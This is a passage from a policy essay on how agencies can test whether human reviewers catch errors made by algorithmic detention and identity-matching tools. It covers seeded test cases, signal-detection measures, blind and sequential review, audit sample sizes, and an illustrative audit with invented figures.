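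People who match faces also miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. In an experiment described in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, volunteers missed 25% of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals also fail to detect rare fake IDs. Reviewers may miss an even larger share at borders, where mismatches are far rarer than in experiments. According to a guess in *You shall not pass*, fewer than 1% of passengers present a fake ID.

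By contrast, a newer experiment by Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, found no significant loss of accuracy when mismatches were rarer. It gave 78 people AI advice on pairs of faces, and rarer mismatches pushed them towards answering "match". However, each person saw only two mismatches in the rarest condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference in accuracy. These participants also got no feedback on their answers, and Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in studies that gave feedback after every case. Officials who review detentions seldom get feedback, so rarity may affect them less than it affected volunteers in the early studies.

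The effect also depends on how often the tool's flags are wrong. In the earlier example of a system screening 100,000 people, a reviewer would see wrong flags all day when targets were scarcest. When half the people were targets, the reviewer would see about a hundred correct flags for each wrong one, making the wrong ones much harder to find.

### Seeded cases

Many airports measure this problem with seeded cases, which are test cases with known answers mixed in with real ones. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many of these images to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

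*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images. But when 51 of the airport's screeners rated a sample of these images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats inserted among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inserted into bags. Screeners may therefore have detected some of the threats because the images looked fake.

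#### Seeding wrongful flags

An agency could test its reviewers by putting flags it knows to be wrong into their queue. The best source would be old cases in which the flagged person later proved the mistake, for example with bank records from another state. Someone outside the unit would change the names, dates and photographs but keep the evidence that should have raised doubts. For a face match, the test case could pair photographs of two people who look alike.

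If a reviewer approves a seeded case, the software must stop the order before it reaches an arrest team. Seeded files also have to look ordinary, because reviewers would soon recognise them if they were shorter than usual or all had the same creation date.

The agency also needs seeded flags that are correct, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every wrong one. This gives two rates for each reviewer: the catch rate H, which is the share of wrong flags rejected, and F, the share of correct flags rejected. Psychologists convert them into a measure of ability, d′, and a measure of caution, c:

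d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Suppose one reviewer catches 84% of wrong flags and rejects 16% of correct ones, while another catches 50% and rejects about 2%. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they are equally good at telling wrong flags from correct ones. But c is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, which means the second reviewer wants much stronger evidence before rejecting a flag. More training in spotting errors would probably not help the second reviewer, so the agency should ask what happens to staff who reject flags.

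*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used both measures to compare four ways of presenting AI assistance with one another and with no assistance. It analysed results from 290 participants, who looked for themes in text. An agency could use the same method to compare two screen layouts before choosing one.

#### Does seeding improve the check?

Seeded cases might also make reviewers more alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls. One block had 250 ordinary trials, a tenth of which contained a T. Another block added 50 trials, either all or half of which contained a T, and gave feedback after each added trial. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials when the block included the extra trials, and their false alarms did not measurably increase.

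In a second experiment, the benefit depended on how often the extra trials contained the same letter as the real ones. Seeded cases should therefore cover every kind of mistake a reviewer might meet. If they all involve mistaken identity, reviewers may get no better at noticing a cancelled warrant. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

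Inserting known cases into reviewers' work is better supported as a way to measure their performance than as a way to improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people do the screening. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. The only one that worked, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms, which for a detention reviewer means rejecting correct flags.

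Reviewers may also behave differently because they know somebody is watching. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants had reason to worry about how others would see them, although no money depended on it. They followed AI advice 4.5 percentage points less often, even though they knew it was 85% accurate. When they rejected the advice, their own answers were right only about 25% of the time. A reviewer who wants to look independent might likewise start rejecting good flags, and the seeded correct flags would reveal this.

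Seeding is more limited for risk scores, because nobody can know whether a forecast was right about someone who stayed in custody. An agency can still seed wrong inputs, such as a conviction entered twice, and see whether reviewers notice them.

### Deciding before seeing the score

In 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, after a computer search and an examiner linked him to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert wrongly confirmed the match. Spanish police traced the print to another man, and the FBI released Mayfield after two weeks. The two FBI examiners who checked the match had known the first examiner's conclusion. The FBI later introduced blind verification for some fingerprint work.

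Forensic scientists have proposed a procedure called sequential unmasking. The examiner analyses the crime scene evidence and writes down the result before seeing the suspect's sample, then receives other information one step at a time. If the examiner changes an answer, the earlier version stays on file.

A detention reviewer could work in the same way. The reviewer would first read the source documents without the tool's score, choose detention or release, and write down the evidence for that choice. The software would then lock that entry and show the score. The reviewer could still enter a different decision, but the software would keep both. If only flagged people reached the queue, reviewers could guess that the tool had flagged each person, so the agency would have to mix in some files on people the tool had not flagged.

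#### Evidence and cost

Experiments partly support this design. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research on interfaces that withhold information or make people commit to a judgement before they see a recommendation. In one-off decisions, these interfaces reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But in an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three interventions of this general kind failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. This result deserves more weight than successes on puzzles because the task is the closest of those studied to detention.

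Answering first does not stop people from giving in to the system afterwards, either. In the face-matching experiment by Hua, Hancock and Carragher, participants answered before they saw the system's advice, yet wrong advice still made their final answers worse. *Thinking Twice* (2026) tests an optional first attempt, which people can make alone before solving two well-known puzzles with ChatGPT. A busy reviewer would probably skip an optional step, so an agency should make the first judgement compulsory.

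Having reviewers write down a provisional decision before they see the AI's advice can also slow them down. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's advice at the start. In another experiment it cites, people who had more time were more likely to drop their first answer and accept the AI's, so extra time does not necessarily make reviewers more independent. Writing down a provisional decision adds little work for an official with 20 minutes and a full file, but an agent in the street may have no file to read.

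Even if the procedure does not improve decisions, its records let the agency count how often reviewers move towards the tool's answer. On seeded cases, the agency can also count how often reviewers abandon a right answer for a wrong one.

#### A second person

In a blind second review, a different official decides the case from the beginning without seeing the score or the first decision. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches requires separate checks, but both people know they are verifying a match.

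When the two officials disagree, at least one is wrong. To find out which, someone has to find evidence outside the file, for instance by phoning an employer or checking a court register. Reviewing every case twice would roughly double the cost. Reviewing a random sample a second time is enough to estimate how often the first reviewers are wrong, although it protects only the people in the sample.

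### Equal reasons and limits on speed

ICE's officers had to write a reason only when they disagreed with their tool. An agency could also require reviewers to give a reason when they agree, on the same form. The most useful question on the form would be which piece of evidence, apart from the tool's output, supports the decision. Reviewers who couldn't name any would have to look for some.

Staff can get around the form by pasting in the same sentence every time. Auditors can count identical reasons and check whether the cited document contains the fact. There is little direct evidence for the equal-effort rule. The closest evidence comes from five studies with 731 participants, also summarised in *AI Watchdog*, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. A form is therefore more likely to work if the original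 record opens next to the flag, because a reviewer who has to search three databases may copy the tool's reason instead.

Reviewers also need enough time. US law limits each person who examines cervical smears by eye to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. It also requires laboratories to recheck at least 10% of the cases that staff have called negative.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops without such a limit, in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's weak points and concentrate on borderline cases. That may be sensible for exam marking, but reviewers who concentrate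 on borderline cases could miss a person whom a screening tool has wrongly flagged with high confidence.

No study has established how many detention cases can safely be reviewed in an hour. An agency could test this by randomly assigning teams a cap of three or six cases an hour, then comparing their catch rates on seeded cases. If the rates were equal, the higher cap would shorten the queue without reducing accuracy. A low cap without more staff would leave people waiting in custody, and some reviewers might still keep a file open for 20 minutes without reading it.

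### How many cases to audit

Seeded cases show how many planted mistakes reviewers catch. An audit of real decisions shows how many mistakes got through. If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen case is free of error is 1 − p, and the chance that n cases all are is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| True error rate | 50 cases audited | 150 cases | 300 cases |
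|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 53% | 78% |
| 1% | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| 2% | 64% | 95% | 99.8% |

An agency that audits 50 cases and finds no errors has learned little, because it would have a 36% chance of that result even if 2% of its decisions were wrong.

When an audit of n cases finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 3 ÷ n. This approximates the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the error rate. After 300 cases with no errors, the limit is about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, an audit of that size would find no errors at most about 5% of the time.

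This arithmetic holds only if the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor notices only half of them, a true error rate of 2% looks like 1%, and the chance of finding at least one error in 150 cases drops from 95% to 78%. If the auditor notices only one error in ten, 300 clean cases are consistent with a true rate of about 10%. The agency should therefore put seeded cases into the audit as well, to measure how many errors the auditor catches.

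The sample must also include people whom the agency detained. Reoffending by released people and complaints are easy to count, but a sample drawn only from those cases would leave out detainees who never complained. Small groups need separate samples. If one nationality makes up 2% of detainees, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them, and finding no errors in six cases is compatible with an error rate as high as 39%.

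An auditor cannot know whether a detainee would have absconded if released, so the audit has to define an error as something a person can verify, such as a mistaken identity, a false entry in the record or a detention that the agency's rules did not allow.

### What has been tried on detention

The randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment is the best test of how a tool affects real custody decisions. It measured how the tool's advice changed decisions, whereas most of the methods above measure whether reviewers catch mistakes.

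| Method | Where people have used or tested it | Decisions to detain |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly showing or hiding the advice | Laboratory experiments | Tried in an American court |
| Seeded cases | Airports, search experiments, a breast-screening study | No published trial known |
| Deciding first | Face matching, puzzles, psychiatric risk of violence | No published trial known |
| Blind second review | Fingerprint examination | No published trial known |
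| Reasons for every decision | ICE's New York office, under a settlement that it did not follow | No fair test |
| Limits on cases | Cervical-smear laboratories | No published trial known |
| Review of past errors | The Home Office's analysis of 385 lost English-test appeals | Partly tried, but not on a random sample |

Bond hearings before immigration judges also provide a second decision in some cases, but not a blind one.

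### A worked audit

Suppose a tool recommends detention 10,000 times a month. (All figures are invented.) The agency first defines an error in writing as a case where the tool identified the wrong person, or relied on a false fact without which it would not have recommended detention. Outside testers then add 200 test cases to the queue, half with wrong recommendations and half with correct ones. At three cases an hour, reviewing all 10,200 takes 3,400 hours, a month's work for about 22 full-time reviewers.

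The reviewers approve 8,900 of the real recommendations and reject 1,100. An outside audit team draws 300 of the approved cases at random and removes the score and the reviewer's decision from each file. It adds 40 seeded wrong flags, as well as 60 rejected cases so that auditors cannot assume every file ended in detention. The auditors spend an hour on each of the 400 files and confirm any suspected error against outside records before counting it.

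| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Seeded wrong flags that reviewers caught | 60 of 100 |
| Seeded correct flags that reviewers rejected | 5 of 100 |
| Errors that auditors found among approved detentions | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| Seeded wrong flags that auditors caught | 32 of 40 (80%) |

The auditors found an error rate of 4%, but they catch only 80% of errors, so the true rate is probably about 5% (4% ÷ 0.8), or about 445 of the 8,900 people detained. Chance alone could have moved the audit result between roughly 2% and 7%. With the same correction, the true number probably lies between about 230 and 770 people.

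The seeded results can be checked against reviewers' actual decisions. If reviewers miss 40% of wrong flags and 445 got through, the tool must have raised about 1,110 wrong flags. At the rates measured on seeded cases, reviewers would have rejected about 667 of those and 444 correct flags, for a total of 1,111, which is close to the 1,100 they actually rejected. A large gap would have suggested that the seeded cases were easier or harder than real ones.

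#### When to suspend the tool

The agency set its threshold for suspending the tool before the audit began, because people can usually find a reason to keep using a tool once they have seen the results. It would tolerate errors in at most 1% of approved detentions. At that rate, auditors who catch 80% of errors would expect to find two or three in a monthly sample of 300, and would find six or more in only about 4% of months. The agency therefore suspends the tool if auditors find six or more errors. It also suspends the tool if reviewers catch fewer than 80% of errors, even if the audit is clean, because it would then be relying on the tool alone.

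The first rule would detect an error rate of 5% in about 98% of months, but a rate of 2% in only about a third of them. To detect smaller problems, the agency would have to audit more cases or combine several months. An error rate of 1% means 89 people are wrongly detained every month. No statistical test can determine whether that is acceptable, so an elected body should decide in public.

In this example both rules require suspension, and the tool stops making recommendations the same day. The agency releases the 12 wrongly detained people the auditors found, but more than 400 others are probably still held, and nobody knows which detainees they are. Reviewers therefore have to decide all 8,900 cases again without the score, which takes 22 people about three and a half weeks. They can start with files that resemble the 12, such as those that drew on the same outdated database.

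Officials meanwhile decide new cases unaided, and auditors keep sampling those decisions, because people without the tool may be no more accurate.

### Who should run the test

The unit that operates the tool should not test it, because its managers chose the software and have promised results. They could pick easy seeded cases, warn reviewers when a test is coming, or explain away errors. They could also stop testing, as the Home Office stopped analysing lost appeals in 2016.

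A national audit office, an inspector general, or a university with a contract that guarantees access and the right to publish would be better placed to run the tests. The tester needs a budget that the agency cannot cut and the power to suspend the tool, or at least a rule that makes suspension automatic. Front-line staff should still help write the seeded cases, because they know what a believable file looks like, but those who do should not review cases during the test.

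The template proposed by Gaube and colleagues could help an outside auditor get started. It sets out who monitors the system, what information they receive, how often they check it and what they have authority to change. Its developers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not on detention. In the hiring case, it showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template describes how oversight is arranged but doesn't measure whether the overseers catch problems, so the auditor would still need the seeded cases.

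Most of this work could be done before launch, as Green argues it should. An agency can run the tool on closed cases, give its reviewers the recommendations and measure how often they catch the tool's errors, while nobody's liberty is at stake. It should publish the results and repeat the test after every change to the software. Publishing the catch rate would not help migrants or suspects game the tool, so the Home Office's reason for keeping IPIC's details secret would not apply.
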